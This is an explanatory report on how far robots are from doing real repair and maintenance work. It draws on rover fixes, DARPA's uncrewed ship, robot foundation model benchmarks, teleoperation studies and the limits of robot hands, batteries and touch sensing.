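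People can work around faults that nobody planned for, even in a machine they can't touch, as they have with NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. Curiosity landed in 2012 with two computers, and engineers switched to the spare the following year after a memory fault. In December 2016, the mechanism that pushes its drill forward stopped working, and the rover had no spare for it. Engineers on Earth spent more than a year working out how to push the drill with the whole robotic arm instead, and Curiosity drilled into rock again in May 2018.

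An older rover, Spirit, lost the use of one of its six wheels in 2006. Its operators drove it backwards, dragging the dead wheel, for three years until the rover got stuck in soft soil. InSight, a stationary lander, ran short of power when dust covered its solar panels. Engineers used its scoop to drop sand near the panels so that the wind would blow the grains across them and carry away some of the dust. This worked for a while, but the dust eventually ended the mission.

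The rovers drive themselves part of the time, but engineers worked out these repairs. They found new uses for an arm and a scoop, tested the commands on copies of the machines in California, and sent them as software. The method works only if the machine can still communicate and move in some way. It also takes a lot of skilled labour per machine, which NASA can justify for a rover that cost billions of dollars but a robotaxi company could not for a car.

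Software may take over some of this adaptation. Epoch AI mentions a system from the company Skild AI that lets robots keep moving with jammed motors or missing limbs. Like Spirit's operators, the system works around the damage without repairing it, though so far only for movement.

### A ship with no crew to repair it

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build a ship that can operate at sea for months without repair. Its No Manning Required Ship programme, NOMARS, has built the USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre vessel with no bunks, kitchen or passageways. Nobody may be aboard while it is at sea. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the design principle "graceful degradation". Individual machines may fail, but enough others should remain working for the ship to reach at least 15 knots after a year at sea. The design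 spreads power generation across several units and includes large batteries and separate propulsion pods.

Defiant's record so far is more modest. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, it sailed about 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days in September 2025, then another 1,000 by the end of that month. It spent the winter in Long Beach, where engineers made changes to improve its reliability, and by late March 2026 it was back at sea for software trials.

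A five-day voyage is weak evidence of endurance. A ship that broke down once every 30 days on average would complete 85% of five-day voyages without a breakdown, but only 5% of 90-day voyages. Defiant may break down much less often, but DARPA's log doesn't yet include a voyage of several months.

Engineers are also still replacing some of the ship's main systems. In November 2026, the boat company Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system, according to Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026). Arc promises that the system will recover from faults by itself and let operators start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that once required a technician. The article, a company press release, gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, not a year.

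Redundancy doesn't remove the need to refuel. DARPA's solution is a refuelling probe that connects to Defiant without anyone on board. The team tested it at sea in September 2025, using water instead of fuel. People still handle the equipment on the ship supplying the fuel, which already has a crew.

### From the ship to the port and the factory

Defiant's repairs will happen in port. DARPA divided the main systems into modules so that yacht yards could swap them quickly. Suppose a crewed ship carries four mechanics on a 90-day voyage, or 360 days of work, while an uncrewed ship needs 12 yard workers for ten days after each voyage, or 120 days. Some of the saving is real, since mechanics at sea spend time waiting for faults, but some of it comes from spare equipment that other people had to build. The uncrewed ship also has to get back to port for repairs, so a small fault that a mechanic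 on board could have fixed in an hour might end the voyage or require a tow.

Expendable drones take this further, since they never come back for repair. The arithmetic is the same as for spare parts, so if each drone has a 40% chance of hitting its target, three independent ones have a 78% chance that at least one will. The army needs a factory that can build three drones rather than a mechanic who can improve the odds for one. If an army uses 100,000 drones a month and each takes two hours of work to build, about 1,250 people have to build them full-time.

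Avoiding repair is therefore a good substitute for a general repairer when a machine is cheap or needs to last only a known, fairly short time. It works poorly for expensive machines that have to run for decades, because they wear out, use up supplies and have accidents that their designers did not foresee. But even for those machines, moving the work to a port or depot brings it much closer to the prepared environment of a factory, where specialised machines already do well. A mechanic at sea has to deal with whatever breaks, in a cramped engine room that may be rolling, whereas in a yard the ship is still, the tools are at hand and the broken module is removed whole.

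## How general are today's general-purpose robots?

Even in a well-equipped yard, somebody has to undo connectors, lift modules out, route cables and refit covers, and the mix of jobs changes with every ship. In theory, one general-purpose robot could do all of this and replace several specialised machines. The best current robots can do simple chores in homes they have never been in, and developers can teach them a new task with a few hours of data. But they fail about half the time or more on tasks they haven't practised, and nobody seems to have published a test of one on a real repair.

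### From camera image to movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of robot foundation model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US start-up Physical Intelligence built one.

Black and colleagues started with a vision-language model, which had learned from web data to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Such a model may recognise a colander and correctly answer that it belongs in a cupboard, but it needs demonstrations to learn how to move one there. Usually, a person teleoperates a robot while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the person chooses. Training then adjusts the model so that, given the same images and instruction, it becomes more likely to produce the person's movement. Language models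 learn to predict the next word in much the same way. Black and colleagues first convert movements into tokens, the short codes that language models use for pieces of text, so that one model can learn from both text and movements.

The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different kinds of robot, captioned web images, and chores that people had broken down into steps like "pick up the pillow".

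Producing movements one token at a time is too slow for controlling a robot, so in a second phase the researchers added a smaller network that produces a whole stretch of movement at once, using a method called flow matching. In training, they mix a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement from the mixture. When the robot is in use, the network starts from noise and removes the predicted difference in ten steps. If the correct angle for an elbow joint is 30 degrees and the noise starts at 80, each step brings the angle about five degrees closer to 30.

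The robot also has to decide what to do next. Given an order such as "clean the kitchen", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces a movement for that subtask. With *o* for the images and joint positions, *c* for the order and *s* for the subtask:

P(a, s | o, c) = P(a | o, s) × P(s | o, c)

The order affects the robot's movement only by determining the subtask. Picking up a plate is the same whether the order was to wash up or to lay the table, so the robot can use one skill for many orders. The model sets target positions 50 times a second, and simple motor controllers follow them.

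A humanoid has to keep its balance as well. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a system in which the VLA sets the walking speed and direction and the targets for the arms and hands, while a separate controller keeps the robot upright. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and replans only when the robot has finished. If a part slips out of the robot's hand early on, the robot may carry on for more than a second as if it were still holding it.

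Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on demonstrations of one task. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task many times and training makes the movements from the better attempts more likely. Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind in November 2025 to make its robots faster and more successful. In March 2026 it followed with a version that speeds up precise tasks using a few hours of data.

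### New homes and new robots

A robot that follows a fixed program can transfer almost nothing to a new situation. Its program contains the coordinates of a screw, so if the screw is two centimetres further left, the screwdriver hits bare metal. A VLA computes its movements from the current image, so they change when the screw's position does. Because one network has learned from many robots, homes and web pages, what it learned from one mug can also help it handle another.

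Black and colleagues tested where this ability came from by leaving out parts of the training data. The robot got worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from its robot data when they left out the web data, and worse at chores in general when they left out the data from other robots. They also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104, while training every model on the same amount of data. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of homes. With 104 homes, the robot did about as well in unfamiliar mock homes as a version trained in those same homes.

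The researchers then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task in each home. The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently, though Epoch AI observes that the robot often needs more than one try. The chores were similar to the cleaning and tidying in the training data. The equivalent in repair would be a robot that can swap a familiar pump in an unfamiliar engine room, which would be very useful, but a mechanic can also deal with a pump they haven't seen before.

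Skills can also transfer between robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, tested one model on three robots: a two-armed research robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo. Each robot could do some tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. The humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained the most from the other robots' data.

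The model's successor came out on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new model controls a humanoid's whole body and can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If that holds up, a company that designed a new repair robot wouldn't have to collect all its training data again. But the announcement gives no success rates, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

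### Broad training against single-task training

A general model would be of little use if a model trained on one task always did that task better. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is probably the most careful comparison of the two. The institute trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. It then fine-tuned the models on individual tasks and compared each fine-tuned model with one trained on that task alone.

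The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and, by Epoch AI's count, 47,000 in simulation. The people who ran the real trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot, and the order was random.

On 16 simulated tasks from the general model's training data, the fine-tuned version was clearly better on three, worse on one, and about equal on twelve. Under conditions that differed from the training, it was better on ten and worse on one. Broad training therefore helped most in unusual conditions, which repair work nearly always involves.

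It also meant that new tasks could be taught with fewer demonstrations. In simulation, the fine-tuned model matched a single-task model with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, the single-task model never finished the job, even with all the demonstrations, and the fine-tuned model did better with 15% of them.

Another of the real tasks, installing a rotor on a bicycle, is fairly close to maintenance. The fine-tuned general model did at least part of the job in every trial, whereas the single-task model sometimes did none of it. The researchers made their tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so the comparison between the models is more informative than the rates themselves.

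But the advantage depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the general model did about as well as the single-task models in simulation and worse on real robots under normal conditions. The researchers later found a data-processing error that may have contributed to this. They didn't test the model on the long new tasks without fine-tuning because they didn't expect it to succeed. Even fine-tuned models sometimes failed in odd ways. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

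### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of everyday challenges for humanoid robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. At the time, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) appeared three months later. The company fine-tuned its latest model on many of the tasks and reported initial solutions to the gold task in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key, and cleaning a greasy pan. In the other two events it managed silver, because its gripper was physically unable to do the gold tasks. Because an outsider chose the challenges, the results are better evidence of generality than if the company had chosen its own.

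The robots were not reliable. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. But broad robot training clearly made a large difference. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data, that model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps.

Most of the tasks took under nine hours of new data, which could make rare repairs cheaper to automate. The hypothetical company with 10,000 repairs a year had 974 types of repair that were too rare to justify a dedicated machine. If each took nine hours of demonstrations, the total would be 8,766 hours, or four to five years of work for one person. Building 974 machines at $100,000 each would cost over $97 million. But the robot would fail about half the time, and someone would have to stage each rare fault repeatedly to demonstrate the repair. A nut seized by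 ten years of mud and rust is much harder to reproduce than a dirty pan.

### Partly finished jobs

Many robot tests report progress, the share of steps completed, alongside or instead of success. This helps researchers distinguish a robot that nearly succeeded from one that did nothing, but it can be misleading for repair. A robot that takes off the guard, removes the burst hose and fits the new one but cannot tighten the last nut may score 90%, even though the truck is no more usable than before the robot started.

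*Gemini Robotics 1.5* relies mainly on progress scores. For eight long tasks, DeepMind combined a planner, which can search the web and break a job into steps, with a VLA, which carries out each step. In one task, the robot had to sort rubbish according to rules it looked up. The VLA alone reached at most 44% progress, while the combination often came close to 80%.

The researchers also recorded why steps failed. With a standard Gemini model as the planner, the failure rate was 44.5%. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 25.5 percentage points, unsuccessful movements for 13, and mistakes about whether a step was finished for 6. With a planner that DeepMind had trained to reason about physical situations, the failure rate fell to 22%. Plans and movements each accounted for 9 points, and mistakes about completion for 4. In the weaker system, bad plans caused more failures than bad movements,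 which is a partial exception to Moravec's paradox. These results are also a reason to expect that better language models will make robots more useful even if their hands stay the same.

### Tasks without practice

A repair robot would regularly face jobs for which it had seen no demonstrations. Researchers call a test "zero-shot" when the robot has had general training but no examples of the particular task.

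Physical Intelligence's π0.7, announced in April 2026, did well on some tests of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it folded T-shirts using a pair of industrial arms with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms. But the robot failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps.

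The air fryer task also led to a dispute about what counts as new. The team found only two training episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some episodes from a public dataset. The Decoder points out that in the public data a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar. *π0.7* (2026) concedes that it is hard to tell what is truly novel and that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. The researchers reply that this makes little practical difference, because the robot still does the task when asked.

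They have a point, since mechanics also recombine familiar actions such as loosening, pulling and cutting. But the difference matters for predicting how the robot will perform elsewhere. If it succeeds because its training data contained something similar, its record in kitchens is a poor guide to how well it would handle hydraulic fittings.

Two companies published larger zero-shot tests in November 2026. LiberAI trained its model, Liber-0, on more than 2.2 million hours of data from people, including recordings from gloves that track the hand. It then had the language model GPT-6 propose 60 tasks and tried each one ten times. LiberAI (2026) reports success in 36% of the trials overall:

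| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking something up and putting it elsewhere | 63.5% |
| Other handling tasks | 34.0% |
| Difficult tasks, including long ones with several steps | 10.5% |

The Chinese company X Square Robot reported that its model WALL-OSS-1.0 had a 55.1% success rate across 312 tasks, including some that involved unfamiliar objects, tools or two arms. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) cautions that this figure doesn't come from an independent source and isn't the chance that a robot will succeed at an arbitrary instruction in a home or warehouse. X Square also uses the model to sort parcels for a customer, but had to fine-tune it for that job.

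The two overall figures can't be used to rank the models, because the companies used different tasks. LiberAI's breakdown is more informative about repair, which most resembles the hardest group of tasks. *Toward Embodied AGI* sets the start of L4 at reliable performance on a broad range of unseen tasks, and neither model comes close to that. Still, a programmed robot would score zero on nearly all of the tasks in the companies' tests.

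Some progress comes from models that weren't designed for robots. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, when connected to a robotic arm and shown video from the robot's point of view, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A painting tolerates small errors much better than a screw thread does, but the result suggests that planning may improve quickly without new robot data.

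### The tasks closest to repair

In March 2026, Epoch AI graded robots on concrete tasks, using the best robot for each. The five grades, from lowest to highest, are "early research stage" (robots have shown only fragments of the task), "significant limits in lab", "validated in lab", "pilot deployment" and "production deployment". The first three tasks below are the closest to repair.

| Task | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
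|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Plugged cables into ports that were easy to reach | Any attempt at the full task in a cramped case |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Held one type of plank in position | Screws, brackets and tools; a person did the screwing |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Turned a key, put earphones in their case, laced shoes | New locks or objects; usually 3–5 times slower than people |
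| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Worked for an hour at a claimed 95% accuracy | Other types of package; about four times slower than people |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Worked in real warehouses | Much movement beyond a fixed place |

The cable task is much like replacing a hose behind a bracket. Flexible cables bend as the robot pushes them, the space is tight, and the robot's own arm can block its view. One robot had inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each, but rigid connectors in the open are much easier. For the assembly task, Epoch AI required a furniture model that the robot had not trained on. This is easier than most repairs in one respect, because every part in the box is new and should fit.

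The grades are several months old and predate π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2. In May 2026, Genesis AI (2026) presented a video of a robot arranging and securing wires in bundles, which Epoch AI might have taken into account. Household chores such as folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were already graded "validated in lab", so the tasks closest to repair were behind the easier household ones.

### Napkins and connectors

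Robots are far more reliable when the task hardly changes. A DYNA Robotics robot folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. According to Epoch AI, it folded more than 850 with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five bad folds. The company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, but a person can easily refold them.

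DYNA says the robot works at roughly 60% of a person's speed. But 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, which would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin. Either the fold is elaborate or the 60% figure is too high.

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs. It claims 99% reliability at human speed, even though the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. If the claim is right, robots can now do one of the movements that repair requires. But the packs on a production line are presumably all alike, with clean sockets in known places. CATL's result doesn't show how the same robot would handle a bent socket or a cable that a mechanic had rerouted.

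These robots achieve about 99% on uniform tasks, compared with 52% for Physical Intelligence's robots on varied tasks after a few hours of data for each. The figures come from different companies and machines, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to variety and how much to the amount of practice. A company that wanted a reliable robot today would probably still train it thoroughly on one task, which would make it a specialised machine even if it had two arms and a head.

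### What buyers use humanoids for

Over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures in the Hindustan Times article, which is mainly about humanoids. The article concludes that performing is in effect the only job such robots do at any scale. The other 40% or so may not all do useful work either, since companies could have bought some of them for trials.

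Price explains this less and less. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan (roughly $23,000). At that price, a robot that could do even a quarter of a mechanic's job would quickly pay for itself in most rich countries. So many buyers want robots for shows and laboratories, which suggests that the robots can't yet do enough paid work.

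People in the industry gave AFP a similar account in June 2026. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says in AFP's article in The Standard that most humanoids on show are either teleoperated or follow very specific paths and chores. AFP describes the use of humanoids at Hyundai and at a BMW site as trials. Xinrui Bi of the humanoid maker AgiBot says there isn't yet enough data to run humanoids fully autonomously at scale.

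### Why demonstration videos mislead

In October 2025, 1X advertised its humanoid robot Neo as the first ready for consumers, but a person off to the side was steering it, according to The Standard. Teleoperation is the most serious way for a robot video to mislead, because the video then shows what the robot's body can do and almost nothing about its software.

Even a genuine video of an autonomous robot is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a robot succeeds 10% of the time and a company films 20 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the company can publish that one. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, the company would need about 300 successes in a row. DYNA's 24-hour run and Figure's hour-long parcel video are more informative than most because they include the failures.

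A video can also leave out the preparation. In the furniture demonstration, the last plank had handles built for the robot. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that it had trained on those locks. Some companies play their videos at up to ten times normal speed. People often reset the scene between attempts, and viewers don't see this support work.

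Athletic stunts are an especially poor guide to how general a robot is. Robots can practise a somersault millions of times in simulation, because simulated floors and joints are close enough to real ones. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, calls the result a "blind gymnast", which performs a practised routine perfectly but crashes when it meets an unexpected kerb. Doing something once is also much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory, as the Hindustan Times article points out. Genesis AI's wire-bundling robot may be as skilful as the company claims, but a video can't show whether it would succeed on the next hundred bundles.

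### A test nobody has run

None of these evaluations includes a machine that had broken down in use. The tasks with the bicycle rotor, computer cables and battery connectors come closest, but people chose those tasks and supplied parts that fit. No robot had to find a fault or free a seized part. There seems to be no published test in which a general-purpose robot returns a faulty machine to service.

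Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Somebody outside the company could collect 100 worn pumps with real faults and give the robot the manual, a store of parts and each pump's symptom, such as low pressure, but not the cause. The testers would record how many pumps still worked a month later, how many the robot had made worse, and how many minutes of human help it had needed. A group of mechanics could repair a similar set for comparison.

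A low score would still be useful, because it would show which steps fail. Friedrich and colleagues' valve-changing robot didn't diagnose faults either, but their small, rather old experiment tested more of a maintenance job than any of the evaluations of general-purpose robots.

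## Is the obstacle the robot's control or its body?

When a robot fails to tighten a nut, its software may have commanded the wrong movement, or its hand may have been unable to make the right one. Trials of autonomous robots rarely establish which was the cause. The difference matters because a company can send better software to every robot it has sold, but has to build and fit better hands one at a time. Experiments in which people operate the robots suggest that the control software causes most failures in short laboratory tasks. These experiments are weaker evidence about work that depends on touch, and they don't show how long the hands last.

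### Brains or bodies

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't more useful. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She leans towards thinking that the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies, as she believes was the case with self-driving cars. People could already drive ordinary cars through a city, so the obstacle was automating the driver.

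Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, states in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck. He imagines an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation. He thinks these two jobs require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that an AI with those skills could also operate machinery. He argues that people have already shown that the machinery is good enough by handling radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, building underwater structures and performing surgery. Amputees also farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch.

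Part of this argument is true by definition. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that one as well as a human operator. How useful it would be with today's robots then depends on how well human operators can work with them. The prostheses are weaker evidence because Binder gives no measurements for them, many wearers have a natural hand on the other side, and the pull of the cable lets the wearer feel some of what the hook is doing.

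The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees two problems with the robots' bodies. Their hands are much less capable than human ones, and the machines use too much energy, break too often and cost too much to repair. He illustrates the second problem with a hypothetical prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

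The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, is more pessimistic about hands. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch that robots lack and that their makers are not trying to record. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. Brooks has a commercial interest, as his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would prefer humanoids.

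*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists problems with both the robot's body and its control. The list begins with hands, but Newman thinks that controlling a hand may be as difficult as building one. It also includes making sense of cluttered scenes, planning how to get a screwdriver into a machine, changing the plan when a bolt is stuck, and knowing where the supplies are. These are all problems of control, and most of them would remain even with a perfect hand.

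### What people can do through a robot

Teleoperation can test the two views because a person takes over control of the robot. If the person can do a task through the robot, its body is good enough for that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the body may be inadequate or the controls may not have conveyed enough of what the person intended or needed to feel.

The most useful measurements come from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared bare hands with four ways of teleoperating a pair of robot arms. The ten tasks included folding a towel, taking the cap off a pen, pouring water and scooping rice, and each was repeated 40 times with each method. In three of the methods, the operator moved small "leader" arms that the robot copied. The table shows the total number of successes across all ten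 tasks and the sum of each task's average time for successful attempts.

| Method | Successes in 400 trials | Time to do each task once | Multiple of bare-hand time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 2.3 minutes | 1 |
| Virtual reality controls | 309 | 24.4 minutes | 10.7 |
| Leader arms | 328 | 18.2 minutes | 8.0 |
| Leader arms with force feedback | 360 | 16.5 minutes | 7.2 |
| Leader arms with force feedback and learned guidance | 394 | 14.1 minutes | 6.2 |

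For the learned guidance, the researchers trained a model on 500 recordings of teleoperation, including failures. While the operator works, the model estimates how likely the current movement is to succeed. If the estimate is low, the leader arm resists the movement and nudges the operator towards a safer one, but the operator can override it.

With this guidance, the robot succeeded in 98.5% of trials, so its arms and hands can't have caused most of the failures with the other methods. This supports Cotra and Binder. But even the best method took about six times as long as bare hands, and at that rate a two-hour hose replacement would take more than 12 hours. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from the robot's motors and how much from operators moving cautiously because they couldn't feel what they were doing. The tasks also didn't need much force, and each arm can carry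 only 3.5 kilograms.

*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to repair, including using a screwdriver, driving nails and replacing a light bulb. These tasks require the hand to turn or shift an object between its fingers. The researchers tried different kinds of control on the same five-fingered hand, which has 22 independently movable joints. When the robot copied the operator's finger movements, it succeeded in 6 of 105 trials. It succeeded in 79 when the operator's movements only set targets for the fingertips and the object, and a learned controller controlled how the fingers pushed, slid and let go to reach them.

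| Task | Copying the fingers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Using a screwdriver | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Using a hammer | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Replacing a light bulb | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The success rate rose from 6% to 75% with the same hand, which is probably the clearest evidence that control was the obstacle. Someone who saw only the first trials might have concluded that the hand couldn't use a screwdriver. The method still needs a motion-capture system to track the hand and the object, about 50 minutes of recorded human movements for each object, and a separate controller for each object, so a mechanic's toolbox would need dozens of controllers.

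Other experiments also found that results depend heavily on the controls. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten participants spent equal time on each of three interfaces. They recorded 481 successful demonstrations with one, 151 with another and 28 with the third. With the best interface, the person guides the robot's arm by hand. This is useful for collecting training data, but it can't be done remotely.

Operators have the most trouble when an object has to move within the hand. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), operators who could only see the hand managed each of ten kinds of grasp at least 80% of the time. A grasp counted as successful if the object stayed in place when the hand turned 90 degrees. In *Smooth Operator* (2026), where the tasks were picking up a card, rotating a cube and pivoting a screwdriver between the fingers, the best control method scored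 only 54%. A robot can avoid such movements in many repair steps, for example by putting the screwdriver down and picking it up again at a better angle, but that takes more time and space.

### How much touch matters

According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to stretching of the skin, and some to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. The last kind lets a mechanic tighten their grip on a greasy spanner before it moves far enough to see.

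Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that to do such tasks, humanoids will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has yet built.

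The videos are good evidence that touch makes a person faster and surer, but weaker evidence for Brooks's conclusion. The woman still lit the match, though it took her 28 seconds. Her brain made up for much of the feeling her fingertips had lost, using her sight and the feeling that remained in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot with equally poor fingertips and equally good control might also manage it, if just as slowly.

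Experiments with robots also suggest that touch helps. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) compared robot operators with and without touch feedback. Feedback raised the success rate on all six tasks, by between 2 and 16 percentage points. It cut the time needed to put a peg in a hole from 35.5 to 31.3 seconds, but slowed some tasks with several stages. The study had only nine participants. Its feedback was also far cruder than what a fingertip senses, so better feedback could help more.

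The controller that Li and colleagues trained used the angles of the finger joints and the object's position, measured by motion capture, but no touch sensors. Exact position data was apparently a good enough substitute for touch, but a robot doing repairs would often lack it. A camera can't see a screw thread behind a bracket, for example, and a robot that feels for one needs sensors in its fingers.

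Touch sensors for robots exist, but they might not last long in repair work such as loosening rusty bolts. Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely* reports that a robot hand with pressure sensors could hold eggs and grapes and turn a hex key around. Newman notes that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but that none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

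Engineers can sometimes remove the need for touch. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), operators used a robot hand to pick up an electric drill and sometimes needed practice to press the trigger, because they couldn't feel it. Binder proposes avoiding such problems by mounting the tool directly on the arm. The robot could then switch the drill on electronically instead of pressing a trigger. It would have to change tools for each step, as factory machine tools already do.

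### Batteries, wires and fingers

Nobody in these experiments operated a robot for as long as a month, so the results don't show whether the hardware would survive long use. A robot hand that can turn a screw under an operator's control may no longer be able to after 100,000 screws.

Unlike human hands, robot hands don't heal minor damage. Brooks claimed in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed robot fingers with enough strength, toughness and working life for real industrial use, and that most robots still had two parallel jaws or suction cups. He gave no lifetimes in hours. The Hindustan Times article reports that the best robot hands now match or exceed human dexterity, but Newman objects that none combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some hands have up to 27 independent joint movements, slightly more than a human hand, but every extra joint adds motors, gears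 or cables that can fail.

Wires that bend with each movement eventually break. The New York company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire in the wrist that bends 20 times a minute for 20 hours a day would reach 20 million in about two years and three months. That would be a good lifespan, but it is the company's target, not a test result.

Batteries limit robots in a more predictable way. The four-legged robot Spot runs for 90 minutes and then needs almost an hour to recharge, according to Stuff (2025). It can therefore work for about five hours of an eight-hour shift, and an owner who wants one always on duty has to buy two. In *Achieving animal endurance in robots through advanced energy storage*, Shi and Pikul (2025) found that mobile robots move about as efficiently as animals but store less than a tenth as much energy for their weight or size,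 so better motors won't give them the same endurance. A robot in a workshop can run on a cable or exchange its battery, but one that has to walk across a mine depends on the energy it carries.

How much a breakdown matters depends on how long the repair takes. In Lee's example, a robot has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If it is away for two weeks, the owner needs three robots to fill one position. If a technician can swap the elbow on site in two hours, the robot is available about 99% of the time. A humanoid that breaks down often could therefore still be useful if its joints were modules, although a person or another robot would have to swap them.

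Price seems to be a smaller problem. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti told the Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent now costs around $50,000, a twentyfold fall that happened mostly for reasons other than size. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as expecting that smaller machines might eventually cut the price of robots by a factor of four, far less than the gains in digital technology.

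A cheap robot can still be expensive to use if its parts wear out quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock. If it worked at a sixth of a person's speed, like the best teleoperated robot above, and spent 40% of its time recharging, it would take about 14 months. If its hands wore out every three months, it would need at least four new pairs in that time. At $5,000 a pair, these would add about nine months to the payback time, and the robot would need more hands during those months too.

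### Where the training data could come from

A capable robot hand is of little use until software has learned to control it. The software learns from recordings of hands at work, but no large collection of these existed, so robot companies are having to make one.

Brooks thinks most of them are recording the wrong things. He quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that teleoperated demonstrations usually leave out the forces at the wrist, fine control of the fingers and any sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that robots trained this way were accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel but not to put a 12-millimetre bolt in its hole. Physical Intelligence's robots have since turned a key in a lock, which takes much better accuracy. Figure and Tesla chose to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which are cheaper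 to collect than demonstrations but contain no force data.

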